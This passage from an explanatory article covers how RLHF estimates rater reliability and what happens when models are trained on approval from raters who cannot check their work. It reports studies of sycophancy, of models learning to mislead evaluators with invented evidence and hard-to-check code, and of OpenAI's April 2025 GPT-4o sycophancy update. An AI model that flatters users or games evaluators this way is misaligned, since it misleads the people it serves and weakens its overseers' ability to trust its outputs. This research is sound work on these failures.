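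$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{AB} - 1)(2g_{AC} - 1)}{2g_{BC} - 1}$$

If A agrees with each of B and C 58% of the time, and B and C agree with each other 52% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64. A is then right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. We can identify A as the expert because A agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other.

A square root can also be negative, so the same labels fit a second solution in which A is right 10% of the time and the other two are right 40% of the time. To rule out this solution, the developer has to assume that most raters are right more often than not.

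The method also depends on mistakes being independent. Suppose B and C share a misconception and so agree with each other 80% of the time, although each is still right 60% of the time and agrees with A 58% of the time. The formula now estimates A's accuracy at 60% and theirs at 89%, almost exactly reversing the accuracies of the expert and the lay raters. More rounds of estimation won't help, because these incorrect estimates fit the labels perfectly.

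### From answers to comparisons

Preference labels need a different version of the method, because they compare outputs rather than naming an answer. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe an earlier one called Crowd-BT, published in 2013. In Crowd-BT, a rater gives the Bradley-Terry verdict with probability $q$ and the opposite verdict otherwise:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = q_i\,\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) + (1 - q_i)\,\sigma(r(B) - r(A))$$

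Under Crowd-BT, a rater with a $q$ of 0.8 picks the better output at most 80% of the time, however much better it is. Under the $\beta$ model, a rater with any positive $\beta$ approaches 100% as the difference in quality grows. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click without reading, and the $\beta$ model suits raters who struggle with close calls. Neither fits a lay rater judging the methotrexate answers. Their difference in quality is very large, so a positive $\beta$ predicts that the rater will almost certainly choose correctly, but the rater may well choose the daily dose.

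Crowd-BT also needs gold labels to set its starting estimates. Shejole and colleagues fit the $\beta$ model without any. In each round, their algorithm gives every comparison a weight $\kappa$, which is highest when the current estimates leave the outcome most uncertain. It then alternates between updating the raters with the scores held fixed and updating the scores with the raters held fixed. The update for a rater is

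$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum d}{2\sum \kappa\, d^2}$$

where $d$ is the current score of the output that the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and the sums run over that rater's comparisons. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs, each with a score difference of 1, and picks the higher-scored output in seven. If the scores stay put, repeated updates settle at a $\beta$ of about 0.85, at which $\sigma(\beta)$ is 70%. A rater who picks it in three gets −0.85.

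The scores in this update come from everyone's labels, so $\beta$ measures agreement with a weighted consensus, and it measures competence only if that consensus is right.

Labels also can't determine the scale of $\beta$, since doubling every score and halving every $\beta$ gives the same predictions. The algorithm therefore rescales the scores to a standard size each round. Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit never gets worse between rounds, though it may not reach the best possible fit. In their experiments on real and synthetic comparisons, the algorithm outperformed existing methods, including when many of the raters were spammers.

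### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. Training adjusts the reward model along with the trust in each rater, which can be positive, near zero or negative. A rater with negative trust is still useful because the system can reverse their choices. All the raters were computer programs, with a $\beta$ of 1 for reliable raters, 0 for guessers and −1 for reversed raters.

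Flipping the sign of every score and every rater's trust leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the system could learn to do the opposite of what was intended. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust in every rater and equal scores for all outputs. The first training step is then roughly a vote, and raters who agree with the majority gain trust. They compared this with starting from large random scores, over 200 runs for each mix of raters.

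| Simulated raters | Learned the right reward, equal start | Learned the right reward, random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters in every possible mix, training from the equal start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. When reversed raters were the larger group, it learned the reversed reward.

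The robots also performed better. With one reversed rater in four, the system succeeded at a difficult robot-arm task about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best rival method, which looks for suspicious individual labels rather than suspicious raters. When data were scarce, reversed raters were more useful than guessers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and two reliable raters out of five, replacing one of the three guessers with a reversed rater raised the average score from 263 to 533.

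These results would be less reassuring if the pool were three lay raters and one pharmacist, judging only answers about drugs that lay people misunderstand. The first vote would favour the lay view. The system's trust in the pharmacist would then turn negative, and it would count the pharmacist's rejection of the daily methotrexate dose as evidence for that dose, which would do more damage than ignoring the pharmacist.

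On a more varied set of questions, the pharmacist would agree with the others most of the time and keep a positive score, though a slightly lower one than theirs. Because each rater has a single trust value across all subjects, the pharmacist's vote would count for less than the others' even on drug questions, where it should count for most. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with context to future work, though they cite an earlier project in which Czempin and colleagues estimated expertise separately for different contexts. Czempin and colleagues assumed that no rater was adversarial and used a trusted set of labels to choose among versions of the model.

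### Adjusting for scale, and choosing whom to ask

Some raters give nearly everything 80 out of 100 and others rarely go above 50, which says little about who is right. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by giving each rater $j$ a slope $a_j$ and an offset $b_j$, so that their rating of an output is roughly $a_j\, r + b_j$. Someone who has rated only a few outputs provides little evidence about their own slope, so the method moves ("shrinks") the estimate towards the average:

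$$a_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\, a_j + (1 - \omega_j)\, a_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much true slopes vary between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in rater $j$'s estimated slope. If a rater's estimated slope is 2, the average slope is 1 and $V_j$ is three times $\tau^2$, the shrunk slope is 1.25.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Across 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one shared slope and offset. Fitting a slope and offset for each rater, with shrinkage, reduced it by 8.58%, to 23.3 points. Without shrinkage, the error was 23.7. Some of the gain came from the offsets alone, and that part remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

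The correction did not change the system's 68.3% accuracy in predicting which of two answers a rater would prefer, because stretching or shifting a scale cannot change the order of the answers. The method is useful for training on numerical ratings, where the size of a difference matters, but it does not measure whether a rater is competent.

Another approach is to choose which rater to ask. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Barnett and colleagues (2023) assumed that the developer knows each rater's $\beta$ and sent each comparison to the rater whose answer would be most valuable. In later work, Freedman and colleagues also estimated the raters' characteristics.

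A less accurate rater is sometimes the better one to ask. If two outputs differ by 1, a label from the rater with a $\beta$ of 2 carries about seven times as much information about the size of that difference as one from the rater with a $\beta$ of 0.5 (measured by Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows an estimate). If they differ by 3, the weaker rater's label carries nearly four times as much as the stronger rater's. The stronger rater would almost certainly pick the better output whether the difference was 3 or 4, so their label does little to distinguish those sizes. If the developer only needs to know which output is better, they should still ask the stronger rater.

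When the developer has to estimate $\beta$ from agreement, using that estimate to choose whom to ask can entrench a mistake. A rater judged unreliable early on gets fewer questions, and so has fewer chances to be proved right.

### The same labels from error and from dissent

The formula shows why labels alone can't show whether a rater is incompetent. A rater with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks the better output 62% of the time when the true difference is 1. So does a rater with a $\beta$ of 1 who sees merit in both outputs and thinks one is better by only 0.5. Likewise, a rater with a $\beta$ of −1 makes the same choices as a competent rater whose values are the reverse of everyone else's. More labels don't help, because the two explanations predict the same choices for every pair.

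Most dissenters disagree with the majority about some things and not others. For example, a rater might always prefer the blunter of two answers, while the majority prefers the friendlier one whenever both are equally informative. If the majority favours the blunter answer in half the comparisons, this rater agrees with the majority half the time and gets a $\beta$ near zero. Someone who clicks at random gets the same estimate, although this rater has been perfectly consistent.

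Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, run into a similar problem with ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, but some users click without much thought. Cai and Li propose drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and assume that user $j$ prefers the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

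where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer it and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive while the stronger model wins only 60% of comparisons. Or the stronger model may deserve to win every time while the user has an attentiveness of 0.2.

Cai and Li's main solution is to assume that $\mu$ is the same for everyone and to estimate it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. This works if all users want roughly the same thing. A user who carefully picks the weaker model's answers half the time because they are shorter would get an attentiveness of zero, and the system would throw out their labels. Where win rates differ, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

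Labels can also mix raters' values with their beliefs about the system in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who chooses the longer road may care more about safety than other people, or may just doubt that the car can steer well enough. In their experiment, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

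### Mistakes that everyone shares

A low $\beta$ describes random mistakes well, but it is a poor description of a bias that raters share. One way to represent such a bias is as a constant pull $b$ towards the answer that sounds better:

$$P_i(\text{weekly} \succ \text{daily}) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_{\text{weekly}} - r_{\text{daily}}) - b\big)$$

Suppose the weekly-dose answer is truly better by 2, every rater has a $\beta$ of 1, and the friendlier wording of the daily-dose answer pulls raters toward it by 2.85. Then 30% of raters choose the weekly answer, and a reward model without the term $b$ scores it below the daily answer by the same 0.85 as before. Fitting a different positive $\beta$ for each rater could stretch or shrink this gap but not reverse it. Giving every rater a negative $\beta$ would reverse the gap, but it would also reverse every comparison that the raters got right.

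*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another possible source of shared bias. People who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer emotional validation sooner. If raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and checks based on agreement would not detect the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this effect but have not measured it.

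Developers can correct for a shared bias if they know what causes it. Shejole and colleagues describe a 2019 method called FactorBT, which estimates how strongly each rater responds to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. Position is an easy case because it should never affect the verdict. Fluency is harder to correct for because a clear answer is better than a muddled one if both are correct, so someone first has to decide how much fluency should affect the verdict.

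### Gold labels and repeated questions

Gold labels make it possible to assess a rater without relying on the other raters. In the example where two lay raters shared a misconception, a test with known answers would show that the expert was right 90% of the time and the lay raters 60%. Even a 20-question test helps. If the pass mark is 15, about 99% of raters who are right 90% of the time will pass, compared with 13% of those who are right 60% of the time.

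On questions of value, a gold label is just the opinion of whoever wrote it, so testing raters against gold labels makes sense only if they are supposed to extend the designers' judgement.

Asking the same question twice shows how much of a rater's behaviour is random. When two outputs differ by 1, a rater with a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the same answer both times only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while a rater with a $\beta$ of 2 or −2 does so 79% of the time. Repeated questions can therefore show that a consistent dissenter is not careless, but a lay rater who always makes the mistake of thinking methotrexate is a daily drug would pass the same test.

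Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in training don't reflect a real preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange ("Hello", followed by a polite offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report, and that 14 were preferences made up on the spot. These classifications are their own interpretations, and because they examined only contradictory ratings, the figures don't show how common either kind of rating is.

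They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Such checks are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater, spaced well apart so that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

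### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of dropping the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting scores above 50 as a yes. They report that the filter flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts produce the percentage.

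The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. A developer who removed inconsistent raters would therefore also remove many of the more permissive ones, and a model trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the permissive ratings as less stable, but they had no gold labels, so the experiment can't show that the stricter ratings were more accurate.

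The measure of consistency makes this worse. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked at how much each person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A low inconsistency value means that a rater scores prompts on the same theme alike. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-injury and 20 to every prompt about school records has an inconsistency close to zero. Another rater reads the details, and within both themes gives low scores to harmless questions and high scores to dangerous ones. Their scores vary about as much within a theme as overall, so their inconsistency is close to 1. The filter would keep the first rater and drop the second, who may well be the better judge.

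In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues say that a question about self-injury should get a lower harm score if the person asking explains that they want to avoid the risks. Following that advice increases the variance of a rater's scores within the theme. It might also explain part of the difference in strictness, because raters who consider a whole topic harmful will give higher scores than raters who make exceptions.

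The filter would also remove some people who are torn, such as someone who scored an AI's agreement with a political statement 63 and then 85. It would keep anyone who is consistently wrong or consistently misunderstands the question. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". They also leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

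A filter based on exact repeats would not penalise people for noticing differences between prompts. It could still remove more people from one side of an argument than the other, so a developer would want to compare the average verdicts before and after using it.

### Reasons and credentials

Asking raters to explain their choices can separate cases that look identical in the labels. If someone prefers the daily-dose answer because "most tablets are taken every day", they have made a factual claim that a pharmacist can check. If they prefer an answer that gives no dose because they don't think chatbots should replace pharmacists, there is no factual error to correct.

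A rater's reasons can also show that they were answering a different question, as with the reader who complained about long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. For high-stakes projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that people with no opinion don't have to invent one.

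Credentials are useful because they don't depend on agreement with other raters. A developer who knows that one rater is a pharmacist can start with a high $\beta$ for that person on drug questions and require strong evidence to lower it. General background is a poor substitute. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Raj found that gender was the only demographic trait reliably linked to how raters used the scale, and the link was weak. Neither study tested the effect of training in the subject being judged.

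A credential should still count only within its subject. Even there, qualified people such as clinicians sometimes disagree on principle, and giving them all a high $\beta$ doesn't resolve the disagreement.

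## What happens when a model is optimised for the approval of people who cannot check its work?

Estimating raters' reliability can improve the labels, but training also changes the outputs that people judge next. Lay raters tend to favour fluent translations even when they contain mistakes. In a fixed set of translations, this only distorts the ranking, but a model trained on the raters' approval learns to produce more of what they favour, including fluent translations with mistakes.

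### Picking the most approved output

Suppose the approval an output gets is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that makes raters like it, such as confidence, polish or flattery. The two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 2 because raters who can't check the content respond mostly to presentation.

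Approval then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.24. A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the most approved one, a method called best-of-$N$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer gains about 5.6 units of approval. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in approval, and so for one fifth of the gain:

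$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} \times 5.6 \approx 1.1$$

Persuasiveness accounts for 4.5 units of the increase in approval. Quality also improved, but a developer who treated the whole increase as a gain in quality would overestimate the improvement fivefold. If an expert who could see quality directly had picked the best output, quality would have risen by 2.5 units.

Under these assumptions, more selection always helps. The most approved of a million outputs is about 2.2 units better than average. But the result depends on how quality and persuasiveness are related. If their correlation is $\rho$, quality rises only when

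$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{approval}) = 1 + 2\rho > 0$$

so a correlation below −0.5 makes selection harmful. At −0.7, the most approved of 100 outputs is about 0.7 units worse than average. Such a correlation is plausible where the right answer is complicated or unwelcome.

The gain in quality also depends on how persuasiveness is distributed. Persuasiveness may have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, meaning that extremely persuasive outputs are more common. If it follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the gain in quality levels off at about 0.7 units, however many outputs the developer generates. If the tail is heavier still, as in a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the most approved of a million outputs is extremely persuasive but only about 0.03 units better than average.

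Training with the drift penalty $\beta$ behaves much like selection. In the normal case, the optimum raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average persuasiveness by $4/\beta$. However, training can also make a model trade quality for persuasiveness. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, and a reassuring sentence adds 2 units of approval while a careful qualification adds 1. A model trained on approval will tend to fill the answer with reassurance, and quality may fall below its starting level because the qualifications are gone.

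### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the best-studied kind of persuasiveness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to affirm both a user who suspects that films are getting longer and one who suspects that they are getting shorter.

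Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, such as a user's remark that methotrexate is a daily tablet. Some of the starting model's outputs agree with the belief and others correct it. Because RLHF at its optimum reweights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, agreement becomes more common exactly when

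$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of output. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high-scoring outputs can determine the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing outputs score 0 and the other 5% score 5. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with $\beta = 5$ lowers that to 47%, but training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 75%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

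Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction determines which kind of output gets the higher average reward from those choices. This may not be the kind that raters choose more often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeing output to a correction in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing output is so bad that only 1% do. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine cases and −4.60 in the tenth, which average to about −0.09. Corrections therefore get the higher average reward, although raters choose agreement more often. Near-unanimous rejection of a few terrible answers can limit sycophancy, provided that raters can tell which answers are terrible.

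The researchers then added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and tested public reward models on them. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-$N$ sampling, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the others, so optimising the reward made answers more truthful on most prompts. Even so, a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

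Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for every output that agrees with a false belief. In the example with a $\beta$ of 1, a penalty of about 1.12 would keep agreement at 50%. They have not tested this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Applying it requires some way of knowing that the user's belief is false, which lay raters lacked.

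### Raters without enough time

Even people with relevant skills may be unable to check an answer in a few minutes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model on approval affects such people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

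The correct verdicts came from readers with no time limit for the reading task and from a full set of tests for programming. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because they had observed that raters relied on a few simple ones.

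| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so raters approved more outputs without getting better ones. The share of wrong outputs that they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Raters spent no less time checking after training. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540).

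The trained model's arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs became harder to read. One passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its tidy structure made the error easy to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled raters far less often.

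*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026) seriously challenges these results. It reports that the original code cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model in training did not receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story. When the three researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

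Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that could handle long texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, the model did little better than guessing. They did not repeat the tests on people or re-run the other two set-ups, although they found that the code for the programming task had also cut off around a third of the problems.

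In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen and colleagues reply that hiding the story from the reward model is realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either. This is reasonable, since a patient reading advice about a drug dose also sees the argument without the evidence. It is a weaker defence of hiding the story from the model being trained. If that model can't find the right answer, it can only raise its reward by becoming more persuasive, which is like setting the spread of quality in the selection example to zero. The experiment is good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

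*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. The model also used four kinds of misleading language more often, including weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%.

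*RLHS* (2025) proposes a possible remedy, which is to simulate what happens after someone acts on an answer and collect feedback with that hindsight. A patient might approve of a wrong dose when reading about it but not after seeing its effects. The remedy depends on the simulation predicting such harm correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can mislead people, and point out that user feedback has led to this in commercial products. The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

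OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and how fresh its data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

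Changes that are harmless separately can combine this way. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 point and signals from user feedback raise it by 3. Flattery is penalised overall as long as feedback has less than a quarter of the total weight. Two changes that each give feedback 15% of the weight would pass if tested separately, since flattery would still be penalised by 0.4 points. Together they give feedback 30% of the weight, and flattery is rewarded by 0.2 points.

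Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. These users seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the model.

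The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

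Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the reward model for thumbs-up clicks was easy to over-optimise. People click thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but he finds it less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answer. Shapira and colleagues likewise conjecture that someone whose question contains a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Neither source tests this directly, but with ChatGPT's buttons, the person who rates the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt.

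After the episode, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The hands-on testers are experts on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so they might notice flattery, but they would be no better than other people at spotting a mistranslated contract.

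When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said it would remain available to paying customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. The model users wanted to keep was not the April update, but their protest showed how hard it can be for a company to overrule its users' preferences, whether or not those preferences are good for them.

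### What flattering advice does to people

Several experiments have since tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

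They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, they became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, their conviction rose by 43% and 62%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on those quality ratings would have rewarded the replies that made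 people less willing to make amends.

Ordinary Reddit users, not experts, judged the poster to be wrong, so the conflict was between the lay judgement of a person in the dispute and that of people outside it. A developer might therefore reduce this sort of sycophancy without hiring experts, by asking people to rate advice given to somebody else. That would not help where outsiders share the user's mistake, as many would about a drug taken weekly.

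Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their results can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison in five studies with 3,075 people. In one study, 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

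Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. These participants seem to have recognised different strengths in the chatbots and picked the one they enjoyed.

In another study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to none for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Users of the sycophantic version reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not differ significantly.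 In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, which focused on conflicts, a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral one did. Part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from the critical replies, which prompted people to reconsider.

Studies also conflict on whether sycophantic chatbots inflate people's sense of being better than average. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost, their main finding was that the chatbots do have this effect, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind after three weeks. Rathje, Ye and colleagues also concluded that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots, and their failure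 to notice the sycophancy, could create "echo chambers".

Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more considerations in favour of what they already leaned towards. On average, it moved people away from those leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had expected it to entrench them. A likely reason is that even a slanted list of arguments contains some that the person had not thought of. Sycophantic advice can be worse than candid advice but better than none, so the comparison group matters in all these experiments.

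Some users do notice the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them, including worry that it validates harmful thoughts. Other participants, including a mental health professional, defended its affirming manner. People who join such discussions have already noticed the flattery, so the discussions are poor evidence of how many users notice it.

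### Style and substance in public votes

Public leaderboards collect approval on a large scale, and companies use them to test, train and advertise models. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are often untrained, anonymous and quick, spending perhaps a minute on a comparison. In that time, a voter can see which answer is longer or better laid out, but can rarely check a proof or look up a source.

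The operators of a leaderboard can adjust for style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry fit:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two chatbots, $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure a feature such as the length of their answers, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. Suppose one chatbot wins 60% of its contests against another, its answers are one unit longer, and $\gamma$ is 0.25. The model predicts that it would win only 54% if both chatbots' answers were the same length. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced this kind of adjustment for length and formatting in 2024.

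Adjusting for style can also remove substance, as correcting for fluency can, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Confidence and flattery are harder to count than words or headings, and a false statistic looks much like a true one.

The reading experiments suggest that public votes contain information about substance. The general reward model, the kind fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, encouraged empty persuasion when it had no access to the story. But in Chandna and colleagues' corrected version, training with a general reward model raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Some of the reward model's ability to recognise correct answers may have come from its underlying language model, which can process a long story in seconds, rather than from the voters. Even so, training on their votes did not prevent it from rewarding correct answers.

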